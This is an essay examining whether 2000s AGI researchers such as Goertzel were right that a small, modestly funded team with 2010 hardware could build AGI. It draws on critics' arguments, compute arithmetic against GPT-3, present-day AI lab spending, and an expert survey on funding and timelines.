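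Partial progress was also hard to judge. Goertzel and Yu reasonably worried that ordinary benchmarks were poorly suited to AGI, because somebody can usually write a narrow program that does well on any specific task. Goertzel also warned in 2010 that 40 per cent of a brain doesn't give 40 per cent of a brain's abilities. If synergy appears only once most of the parts are in place, weak results before then are little evidence against the design. But a funder would then have to pay for most of the system before finding out whether the main idea was wrong.

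Later AI suggests that such an elaborate design wasn't needed, at least for language. In Agiledrop's *What's missing in today's artificial intelligence*, an interview from soon after ChatGPT became popular, Voss said that every AI researcher he had met was amazed by how much "these relatively simple systems can do". But RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84 per cent of the AI professionals in a survey thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, the researcher Francesca Rossi favours combining neural networks with structured reasoning, although one of her reasons, that the networks fail at simple arithmetic, quickly became outdated. Goertzel's belief in combining methods is still respectable, but it doesn't follow that CogPrime was the right combination.

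### The research that remained

In his 2010 budget post, Goertzel acknowledged that his team would have to solve several research problems, each worth a PhD thesis, before the whole design would work. He trusted his experience to distinguish such problems from hopeless ones. Even if he judged each problem correctly, he could still have been wrong about the whole project.

Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 such problems and that the team had an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each one on time. The chance of solving all 20 would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. To reach the 80 per cent chance of success that Goertzel gave in 2009, the team would need nearly a 99 per cent chance on each problem, even if nothing else could go wrong.

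Goertzel could reply that the parts can substitute for one another. If any 18 of the 20 solutions were enough, the chance of success would rise from 36 to 92 per cent. The outcomes might also not be independent, because a team that can solve one of the problems is probably good at the others too. The more the successes go together, the closer the chance of solving all 20 gets to 95 per cent. The 36 per cent figure therefore shows how quickly small doubts can add up when a project needs everything to work, and is not an estimate of CogPrime's chances.

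Cognitive synergy makes this reply less convincing. The methods are supposed to need one another because none is good enough alone, so if one fails, the others work less well too. Some methods may overlap, as when the simulated world shows whether a tower will fall and the system doesn't have to reason about it. But a part becomes harder to do without as the design relies more on the methods working together.

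Loosemore thought a list of separate problems missed the main danger. He argued that as an AGI grows, subtle interactions between its components begin to dominate its behaviour, and engineers can no longer predict the whole from the parts. In logical inference, he said, programmers can make sure that each step preserves truth, but the system's intelligence depends mostly on the mechanism that chooses which steps to take. He doubted that Goertzel could deal with such difficulties if he had someone "throw a Ph.D. at each one separately". If Loosemore was right, the hardest research would have begun after the team had finished the individual parts.

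Goertzel's 2010 plan, which set a number of people for each job and allowed five years to finish, was also open to what psychologists call the "planning fallacy". This is people's tendency to estimate a project's length by imagining its steps, without paying enough attention to how long similar projects took. Nobody had completed an AGI project, so he had no record to correct his estimate with. That was a good reason to give a much wider range than three to eight years.

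### What critics said at the time

Few people had studied the design closely enough to criticise it in detail. Goertzel knew he couldn't expect a donor to read 900 pages. In a later online discussion, one participant complained that hardly anyone there could find a specific technical fault in the design.

Mark Waser, who posted on the same mailing list as Loosemore, had read the detailed Novamente design. He firmly believed that somebody could build an AGI on top of it and thought that Goertzel's team had done wonders with what they had. But he also saw huge "a miracle happens here" holes in the design. He wrote that Novamente was very good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but that the design did not yet cover abilities like reasoning by analogy, for which Goertzel only had plans. Waser thought that part of its great promise came from how much of it was still undecided. Yet Goertzel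 was already saying at the time that the design could reach powerful AGI in five years. He may have filled some of the holes by the time he finished his manuscript in 2010.

Yudkowsky objected to a whole style of AI design. He was a co-founder and research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Goertzel was director of research and which had helped to pay for OpenCog. In August 2008 he published *Dreams of AI Design*, an essay about people who think that having a mind tells them how minds work. He argued that introspection reveals very little of what the brain does. A designer who labels boxes with familiar mental words and joins them with arrows may feel that the diagram explains something, but the designer's own brain supplies the meaning of the words, and the computer will not have that help.

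He contrasted this with explanations that a programmer can use. For example, you make progress on a chess program when you think of searching a tree of possible moves and replies, assuming that each side picks its best option. Repeating that the program should make good moves, meaning moves that tend to win, gets you no closer to writing it. Another of his examples came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Your burglar alarm goes off and you conclude that someone has broken in, but then you hear that there was a small earthquake and change your mind. To build a machine that reasons this way, you need the mathematics of conditional independence, which describes when one fact stops being informative once you know another.

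CogPrime does reasonably well by this standard in some places and badly in others. Its logic system calculates with probabilities, and MOSES is a definite procedure for improving programs. Anyone could run either and see what it does. Its process for creating concepts is a collection of rules of thumb, which sounds closer to a labelled box. The claim that all the parts would help one another when they got stuck was vaguer still. Yudkowsky did not object to complicated designs as such. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter written for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing, had described intelligence as a system of interdependent, specialised processes. By 2008 he was insisting that a designer should understand how each process works before trying to build it.

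In the comments under the essay, he said that most people who hoped to build an AGI thought only about which techniques were hard or easy to apply, and overlooked the scientific problems that nobody yet understood. If science continued at its current rate, he wrote, within a century or so a single graduate student might be able to build a safe AGI in six months. The hard part would be the century of discoveries before that, which a better-funded team of programmers could not skip.

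Goertzel joined the discussion to defend himself. He admitted that he had no mathematical proof that his design would work and no rigorous calculation behind his dates. He said that his judgement might be mistaken, but that it was not "a naive or stupid mistake". He cared more about knowing what to do next than about knowing exactly how long it would take.

Hanson questioned whether engineers needed to understand intelligence. He expected them to copy a human brain in software within about half a century, and thought other approaches would produce AGI sooner only if they weren't too hard. Yudkowsky challenged him to name a case in which people had first reproduced something useful in nature by copying its low-level biology without understanding it. Hanson (2007), in *What best evidence for fast AI?*, conceded that he knew of no important cases, but pointed out that people record music, move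 software to new machines and copy complicated devices that they don't fully understand. If he was right, AGI could arrive without the missing insights or Goertzel's team. But a few million dollars a year would hardly have paid for copying a brain.

In a later discussion, a critic who said he knew little about AI but something about software argued that large programs were too brittle for anyone to build an AGI with current tools, even with the right general idea. He compared it to building an aeroplane with Neolithic tools. Another participant replied that we understand both aeroplanes and Neolithic tools, but nobody understood AGI well enough to know which tools it required. The critic answered that OpenCog could succeed only if some AGI program was simple enough to write with existing tools and OpenCog's developers had the right idea of how to write it. He thought each of these was improbable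 and both together "vanishingly unlikely".

The OpenCog developers answered both points. One cited years of published papers as good evidence for the design, though not a formal proof, and said it needed no major conceptual breakthrough. He thought it was unlikely to take more than about 20 years with adequate funding. Joel Pitt, one of the project's co-founders, asked which tools the critic wanted that nobody could build with existing ones, and said nothing would improve if everyone waited for them. Another participant gave the project's own date of 2019 to 2021 about a 12 per cent chance, and said people are usually too optimistic about their own projects. At those odds, a cheap project with an enormous possible payoff might still have been worth funding, even for a donor who doubted its schedule.

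### Would a dozen people do?

Goertzel wanted ten or so people for the AI itself because he thought small, close teams produce the breakthroughs in software. He had a point. A dozen people form 66 pairs and can keep track of one another's work, while 33 people form 528. When all the parts of a design must work together, a misunderstanding between two programmers can do a lot of damage. Small groups have also produced some important software, including the first version of the Unix operating system.

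But people have heard mostly of the small teams that succeeded. The Unix programmers also knew an operating system was possible, because they had used others. And if a dozen people are enough, the neglect argument becomes weaker, because even a small field can have a dozen people. Webmind alone had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. Goertzel said it had taught him valuable lessons, many about what not to do.

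The better evidence that focus was missing comes from OpenCog. In a comment on Goertzel's 2010 post, a former contributor complained that the project had "too many philosophers and not enough actual engineering", and that code he had written two years earlier was unused. He wanted the leaders to settle on an engineering plan and find programmers who would stick to it. He thought paying people was the brute-force way to do this and wouldn't guarantee success.

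Goertzel called the comment obnoxious and ill-founded, and listed recent work, including a version of MOSES that could run across several machines. But he agreed that progress had slowed since 2008. The Singularity Institute had stopped funding development after a change of management, and fewer of Novamente's contracts now involved OpenCog. Two PhD students in China were starting on different parts of the system, and four students in India were improving a component of the language software as a school project. Goertzel had good reason to think the project would move faster with a dozen experienced people on steady salaries working together every day, whether or not it led to AGI.

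### Dantzig and the Manhattan Project

Supporters of the ten-year date also thought that expecting to succeed would help, and they illustrated this with a true story. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics class and copied down two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He found them harder than usual but handed in solutions some days later. They were famous unsolved problems, and he might never have tried them if he had known that.

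The story is a good warning against giving up too early. But Dantzig's problems were precisely stated, and one person could solve them with the mathematics of the time. His confidence got him to try, and it wouldn't have helped if the solutions had needed another 50 years of mathematics. AI's early researchers were also confident, and they still failed. Someone in the 2008 discussion asked whether AI was hard like flying before the Wright brothers, like proving Fermat's Last Theorem, or like time travel. All of these look impossible before anyone has done them, and you can't tell from your confidence which kind of problem you have.

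The other favourite comparison was the Manhattan Project, in which a concentrated effort built an atomic bomb in about three years. But when the US Army took charge in 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for more than three years. They knew that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms, and which form of uranium a bomb would need. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had estimated how much of it was necessary. Their figure was much too low, but they had a theory from which to calculate it. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced a controlled chain reaction.

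In 1944 the Manhattan Project's scientists at Los Alamos found that their simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium, and they had to develop a much harder one in about a year. So an intensive, well-funded project can solve serious research problems under a deadline, which somewhat supports Goertzel's view. But those scientists could calculate whether a proposed bomb was likely to explode, while Goertzel had no comparable theory for calculating whether a proposed AGI would think. The Manhattan Project also cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, so its success is weak evidence of what 33 people could do.

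Yudkowsky had once believed in a Manhattan Project for AI himself. In 1996 he wrote that with $100 million a year he would have a reasonable chance of bringing about the Singularity by 2005. By 2008 he had forgotten writing this, until a reader reminded him. When another reader asked how he would now spend that kind of money, he replied that a Manhattan Project was the last thing anyone needed. He asked for $5 million a year for ten researchers and ten students, and perhaps another $5 million a year for outside projects. With luck, he said, they would be ready to start coding in less than a decade. Goertzel had named a similar sum in the same discussion, but Yudkowsky would have spent it on working out what to build.

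## Why did they think computers were already fast enough?

Goertzel, Voss and Arel thought a well-designed mind would need far less computing power than a copy of the brain, so they expected hardware to be a minor expense. Goertzel's 2010 budget paid for 33 people and left little for machines.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Kurzweil had estimated how fast a computer must be to match a human brain. In the simplest version of his estimate, the brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and he assumed that each connection performs about 200 calculations a second. That gives 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 200, or 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. When someone quoted a Kurzweil figure of about 10<sup>17</sup> to Voss, he called it far too high because it assumed that engineers would copy the brain, whereas people had built aeroplanes without copying birds.

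Even people who started from the brain disagreed widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs that did a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed several methods in 2020 and thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

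Voss was right that an estimate for copying the brain doesn't set a minimum for every other design, but other designs don't necessarily need less. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, yet they use far more power than birds. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane had a 12-horsepower engine, and the lack of a light enough engine had held back earlier designers.

Language models are a fair test of his argument, because nobody built them by copying the brain. Running one takes surprisingly little calculation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At four tokens a second, roughly the speed of speech, it needs 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, or about one seventy-thousandth of the figure that Voss rejected. A good graphics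 card in 2010 could nearly reach that speed, although it couldn't have held the model in its memory. GPT-3 was not human-level AI, but it could write fluent prose, and Voss was much closer than Kurzweil on the speed needed to run such a program.

Kurzweil's figure was for running a mind, but a system that learns from data also has to be trained. Training GPT-3 took as many operations as running it in conversation for about 7,000 years. Any forecast of what AGI would cost has to include both training and running it.

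Arel thought that a modest cluster of computers would be enough for a rudimentary AGI. Goertzel guessed that the server farms of Google or Amazon might be enough. The New York Times estimated in 2006 that Google had more than 450,000 servers. If AGI needed that many, enough computing power already existed, but a project with $5 million a year could not have afforded it.

The draft Goertzel and Yu wrote in about 2011 was much closer to Arel's view. They planned to buy laptops for the developers, at least two servers a year and, in 2012, a machine with NVIDIA's new Kepler graphics processors. One of OpenCog's servers at the time had 16 processors and 96 gigabytes of memory. They expected hardware to take less than 10 per cent of the budget because it was getting cheaper so quickly. They budgeted just under 7 per cent for hardware and 77 per cent for staff.

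### Machines and salaries now

Today's leading AI companies spend far more on machines than on people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's stock-market filing. It spent $1.7 billion on employees that quarter, according to Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent $5.80 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it spent on staff, while Goertzel and Yu planned to spend 9 cents on compute for every dollar of staff costs.

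Low pay doesn't explain the difference. The average Anthropic employee cost $106,920 a month, and Goertzel had allowed $130,000 a year.

But Anthropic also needs computers to serve its customers, and a research project would not. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, separates computer use for research from computer use for serving customers at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

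| Who and when | Hardware or compute | Staff | Hardware or compute per dollar of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Yu's plan, per year | $50,000 | $575,000 | $0.09 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025, research only | $183 million | $72 million | $2.54 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025, research only | $142 million | $48 million | $2.96 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, including service to customers | $9.863 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.80 |

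Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 spending also supports this, though Epoch calls it somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports. Of $9.7 billion in expenses, $4.1 billion went on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The only account for OpenAI is second-hand. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and says that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

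At MiniMax's ratio, Goertzel and Yu would have spent about $1.7 million a year on machines, 34 times what they planned. This doesn't prove that they needed to spend that much. These companies buy a lot of compute because their methods improve with more of it, and CogPrime was a different kind of design. But the companies' spending shows that the methods that have worked best so far would not have fitted into an AGI budget of the 2000s.

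### What $2.5 million would have bought in 2010

If Goertzel had received his $25 million in 2010, he could realistically have spent 10 per cent of it on graphics processors, since his budget left about $700,000 a year for hardware and an office.

NVIDIA launched the GeForce GTX 480 in March 2010 at $499. The card could do up to 1.345 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. Goertzel could have bought about 5,010 of them for $2.5 million.

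No program keeps every chip busy all the time, so the total also depends on utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a program achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main part of training on modern chips. At 25 per cent, over the 1.58 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds in five years, the cards would have done:

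5,010 × 1.345 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.25 × 1.58 × 10<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

A tenth of Goertzel's budget would have bought about 84 per cent of the computation used for GPT-3, or between 51 and 118 per cent across Denain and Wu's range of utilisation. The 2000s view therefore looks much better than it does when judged by what companies spend today.

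The cards would have fallen far short of the computing used to train a more recent model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs for the models it released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, including GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a modern chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. At $2 an hour and 25 per cent utilisation, $500 million buys about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly 800 times what the 2010 cards could have done in five years. The full ranges for price and utilisation give about 340 to 1,600 times. This total covers several models, so the largest of them used somewhat less. As a check, Epoch AI found that OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT until GPT-5, which would put GPT-4 at about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or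 120 times the 2010 total.

The calculation for 2010 is also too generous, mainly because it leaves out electricity. Each card drew up to 250 watts, so 5,010 of them would have used about 55 million kilowatt-hours in five years. At 10 cents each, that comes to $5.5 million, more than twice the price of the cards, before any cooling. The cards would also have needed computers to run in. If those cost $250 per card and the $2.5 million had to cover them and the electricity too, Goertzel could have afforded only about 1,350 cards. They would have done about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a quarter of GPT-3's total.

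Memory would have been another problem. Training a model like GPT-3 takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for its value and the numbers used to update it, or 2.8 terabytes in total. A GTX 480 had 1.5 gigabytes, so the 1,350 cards would have had about 2 terabytes between them. They would also have had to exchange data constantly over slow links. Cards in the same machine could exchange up to 8 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for NVIDIA's H100 chip of 2022, and links between machines were usually even slower. Thousands of cards working on one model would probably not have reached 25 per cent utilisation.

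The software didn't exist either. Researchers in 2010 would have had to write their own programs to split a network across thousands of cards and to recover when a card failed. They would also have needed hundreds of billions of words of reasonably clean text. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplied most of GPT-3's training text, was only a few years old.

CogPrime might not have made much use of the graphics cards, which are good at doing the same simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. DeSTIN, Arel's perception software, could have used them, but CogPrime's reasoning system worked by following links through a network of facts, which graphics cards do poorly. A team using GPT-3's methods would have got more from the same hardware, but nobody knew those methods yet.

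### The cost of finding out what works

The calculation assumes that the 2010 team would have spent all five years training one system and would have got it right the first time. But AI companies use most of their research compute for other things, such as trying out ideas on small models, creating artificial training data, and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of the spending goes on the final runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research compute spending from the companies' stock-market documents. They then estimated the number of operations behind each released model and converted it into dollars using ranges for utilisation and chip prices. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from those ranges. Their figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's earlier work.

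| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because about 40 per cent of the company's final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million to train. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips are less busy during experiments, when jobs fail or wait for someone to fix them.

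Even with free electricity, if the 2010 team had divided its compute as OpenAI did, it would have had about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations left for the final system, a twelfth of GPT-3's total.

A company that follows others should be able to skip some experiments by reading their papers or training on their models' output. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to decide. In Epoch AI's view, copying clearly hasn't removed the cost of experiments, since both Chinese companies still spend far more on them than on final runs. Goertzel's team could not have saved even that much, because nobody had built an AGI for them to copy.

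The total hardware available for experiments has grown enormously. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research. The 5,010 cards of 2010 together had the peak speed of about seven H100s.

### Compute against algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, so perhaps a cleverer team could have used much less. Several recent studies estimate how much of AI's progress came from better algorithms and how much came from more compute.

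Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by estimating how much compute an old algorithm would need to match a new one. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the calculation, it is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used this method to compare hundreds of past language models. They found that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute that developers used had grown about ten-million-fold. The combined gain was a little over 11 powers of ten, of which better algorithms supplied about 38 per cent and compute the rest.

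The economist Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the figure for algorithms may be about ten times too high. Newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell from past records which improved the results.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models, added or removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much compute each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency. All the changes they tested, combined, made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the standard network for language before the transformer. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for changes they couldn't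 test, such as better data, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

They then compared networks of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low standard of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. By extending the trend, they estimated an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels, which they put at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

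The other large gain that depended on scale came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, and GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that model size and text should grow together, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change contributed another factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, all these gains come to about 3,360, which is 6.5 times less than Ho and colleagues found. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the total came from the two changes whose benefit depended on scale.

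A small project would have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the whole improvement at 10<sup>16</sup> operations was only about 20-fold, compared with the 32-fold improvement they expect from ten years of hardware progress.

This would have put the 2010 team at a great disadvantage, since it would have had LSTMs but no transformers. At a ratio of 352 to one, training an LSTM with 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations is equivalent to training a transformer like GPT-3 with less than 8 × 10<sup>20</sup>, about one four-hundredth of what GPT-3 received.

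The 352 is an extrapolation, because the largest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size. A small error in the trend therefore changes the figure a lot, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the gap between the two trends by 25 per cent either way. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and haven't put the same effort into large LSTMs, so LSTMs may look worse than they need to. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and they cite Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) for the possibility that newer datasets matter more than they allowed for.

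The question of scale has become important to forecasters as well, because it affects what automated AI research could achieve without more computers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simple model in which capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

In the main version, better algorithms raise *b*, so a small laboratory and a large one gain equally. If better algorithms raise *k* instead, the line becomes steeper and whoever has more compute gains more. For example, if *k* rises from 1 to 1.2, a project with 10<sup>16</sup> operations gains 3.2 points of capability, and one with 10<sup>26</sup> gains 5.2.

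*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and treats it as settled that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales. That is too strong, since the results rest partly on extrapolation. The paper also describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to take advantage of them. If even a moderate version of this is true, better ideas could not have fully made up for the 2000s forecasters' lack of computing power, because some of the best ideas need that power to be useful.

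Small machines also make good ideas harder to recognise. An improvement that is worth hundreds of times more compute on a huge model may be worth only a few times more on a small one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some improvements may look harmful at first. A team with a few servers could have had the right idea and dropped it because it seemed to help too little or to do harm.

### The case for small machines

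The transformer is a good argument for the 2000s view. Its inventors at Google reported in 2017 that their larger version took about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train, using eight graphics processors for three and a half days. At 25 per cent utilisation, the 1,350 cards that Goertzel could have afforded in 2010, electricity included, would have done that much calculation in about 14 hours. Researchers could therefore have tested the most important idea behind today's AI on the hardware of 2010. They lacked the idea, and perhaps the years of work on neural networks that led up to it.

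He might have got much further with the knowledge of 2023. According to Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the improvements since the first transformers, including a better balance between model size and text, together reduce the compute needed by a factor of nearly ten. With those improvements, the 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations from those 1,350 cards would have been equivalent to about twice GPT-3's total. The memory would have been sufficient too, because the best model for that much compute would have had only about 24 billion parameters. Slow links between the cards might still have ruined the plan, but otherwise a $2.5 million computer from 2010 could have produced something like GPT-3.

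This supports Voss's claim about hardware but undermines his claim that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. It also doesn't show how anyone could have acquired that knowledge by 2010. Researchers learned how to balance model size against the amount of training text by training more than 400 models, and many other lessons came from experiments that would have taken far too long on a cluster like Goertzel's.

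Efficiency has improved since 2023 as well. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gained as much as they would have from ten times more compute in the main phase of training, although they cost more to run. Hardware has also become much cheaper. At Denain and Wu's prices, renting enough of it to train GPT-3 would now cost about $700,000, well within a budget of a few million dollars a year.

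The human brain is the best reason to think that far more efficient methods are possible. At Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a child's brain performs about 9.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in its first three years. The 5,010 cards could have done nearly three times that, so Goertzel's hardware would have been enough for his AGI toddler if his software had learned as efficiently as a child does. At 10<sup>17</sup> a second, the child's brain would have done about 35 times as much as the cards. Neither figure includes the evolution that had already adapted the child's brain to learning.

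Nobody knows how to write software that learns as efficiently as a person. By the age of three, a child has heard perhaps tens of millions of words, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Even if the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, it performs only 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 20 years, less than a third of the estimate for OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 and early 2025. Engineers did find a way to build capable AI without copying the brain, as Voss expected, but so far training it has taken more calculation than the brain needs to learn.

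Some researchers, including Voss, still think human-level AI will need little hardware. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like the brain, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that a future kind of AI would need far less compute than language models do, so a small group might be able to build it. But he thinks researchers haven't yet discovered how such an AI would learn. If he is right, Goertzel's 33 people might have had enough computers without knowing what to program.

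## Did their colleagues agree that money would bring it sooner?

Most did not, judging by a survey that Goertzel helped to run. In March 2009 he, his sociologist father, Ted, and the risk researcher Seth Baum questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. The others included the lead researchers of small AI organisations, two corporate researchers and a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

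The three asked when AI would pass a Turing test, do as well as a third-grade schoolchild, produce Nobel-quality science and surpass humans. Respondents gave their dates once assuming existing funding and once assuming an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research, although a typing error sometimes changed the figure to $1 billion. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the extra money moved the dates by only a few years.

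Without the extra money, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. If "a few years" means five, $100 billion a year would have cut the wait for a 50 per cent chance from 31 years to 26. Goertzel was already far more optimistic than that.

### Why they doubted it

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported why respondents doubted that massive funding would bring AGI sooner in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a summary for the magazine h+. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated, capable people, and that these didn't depend on massive funding. One argued that engineers would build AGI with tools made using earlier tools, and that each generation of tools would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Several thought huge sums would slow the work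 down, because scholars would turn to "making money and administration". Another expected the money to corrupt the field and eventually suppress dissent. Many feared it would go to the wrong projects, and several mentioned well-funded efforts that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project.

The argument about tools is the most damaging to a ten-year forecast because it applies to any budget. If each generation of tools has to mature before anyone can build the next, more funding can't shorten the wait. The argument about theory is closer to Goertzel's own view. He also wanted a small number of very able people, whose salaries would require funding, but he thought most of the theory was already done.

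Several respondents recommended modest grants to a variety of groups over a Manhattan Project for one approach. In the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) also reported that the experts were especially sceptical of massive funding for relatively few approaches. This makes sense given how little they agreed on technique. Most favoured designs that combined several methods, as Goertzel did, but no specific technique had strong support from more than a few. Their advice still left room for a grant of a few million dollars to Goertzel, as long as other groups were funded too.

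One respondent thought that money could bring AGI within ten years. In a blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), he wrote that the right people could do it for well under $500 million, not counting what others would spend anyway on electronics, computer science and narrow AI. But he thought a government would have trouble knowing who the right people were, so he proposed starting many teams on $10 million to $30 million each and moving money towards those with the best results. He thought such a programme would almost certainly succeed with $2 billion to $4 billion over ten years.

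Goertzel's $25 million plan would have fitted into this scheme as one of the starting grants. By this respondent's estimate, a funder who didn't know whom to back would have to pay at least four to eight times as much as one who did. He gave no calculation for either sum, but he did account for the cost of finding the right team, which Goertzel left out of his budgets because he assumed the funder had already found it.

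### What Goertzel's own odds imply

Goertzel's two forecasts from 2009, 70 per cent within twenty years at existing funding and 80 per cent within ten with $3 million a year, give a rough idea of how much difference he thought money would make. If the chance of success in any year is a constant *p*, the chance of still not having succeeded after *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. So:

Existing funding: (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.30, which gives *p* ≈ 5.8 per cent a year

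With $3 million a year: (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.20, which gives *p* ≈ 14.9 per cent a year

The money would multiply the yearly chance by about 2.5, or the underlying rate by about 2.7 if the chance builds up continuously instead of in yearly steps.

But Goertzel also gave a 98 per cent chance within thirty years, which doesn't fit a constant rate. At 5.8 per cent a year, the chance after thirty years would be only 84 per cent. Raising it from 70 to 98 per cent in the third decade would take an average yearly chance of about 24 per cent. He evidently expected the odds to improve as the work went on, which is reasonable for someone building one large system piece by piece.

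If the odds start low and rise, the money has to do more in the first ten years than the constant rate suggests. One smooth curve that fits both of his forecasts for existing funding is:

chance by year *t* = 1 − 0.30<sup>*x*</sup>, where *x* = (*t*/20)<sup>2.9</sup>

This gives about a 15 per cent chance by the tenth year, compared with 45 per cent at a constant rate. Spending $3 million a year would then raise the ten-year chance from 15 to 80 per cent, a level it would otherwise not reach until about the twenty-second year. Other curves would give different figures, and Goertzel was surely not calculating this precisely. Still, he seems to have expected $3 million a year to save about twelve years, while his colleagues expected a sum about 33,000 times larger to save only a few.

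### Can both be right?

They could be, because the first few million dollars may do far more good than the next hundred billion. A researcher who spends most of the week consulting gains a lot from a salary. Once everyone capable of the work has a salary and a good computer, any further money has to go to people who are less capable or less interested. The typing error doesn't affect this much, since even $1 billion a year is more than 300 times what Goertzel wanted.

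A budget of $100 billion a year could fund every small team in the field. If $3 million would have saved the right team a decade, some of the larger sum should have reached that team and saved at least as much time. Anyone who expected the larger sum to save only a few years must have believed either that no team could work that fast, however much funding it had, or that the money would not reach the right team or would hinder it. Respondents gave reasons of both kinds. Only the first kind contradicts Goertzel, who could have agreed that a government would waste most of the $100 billion.

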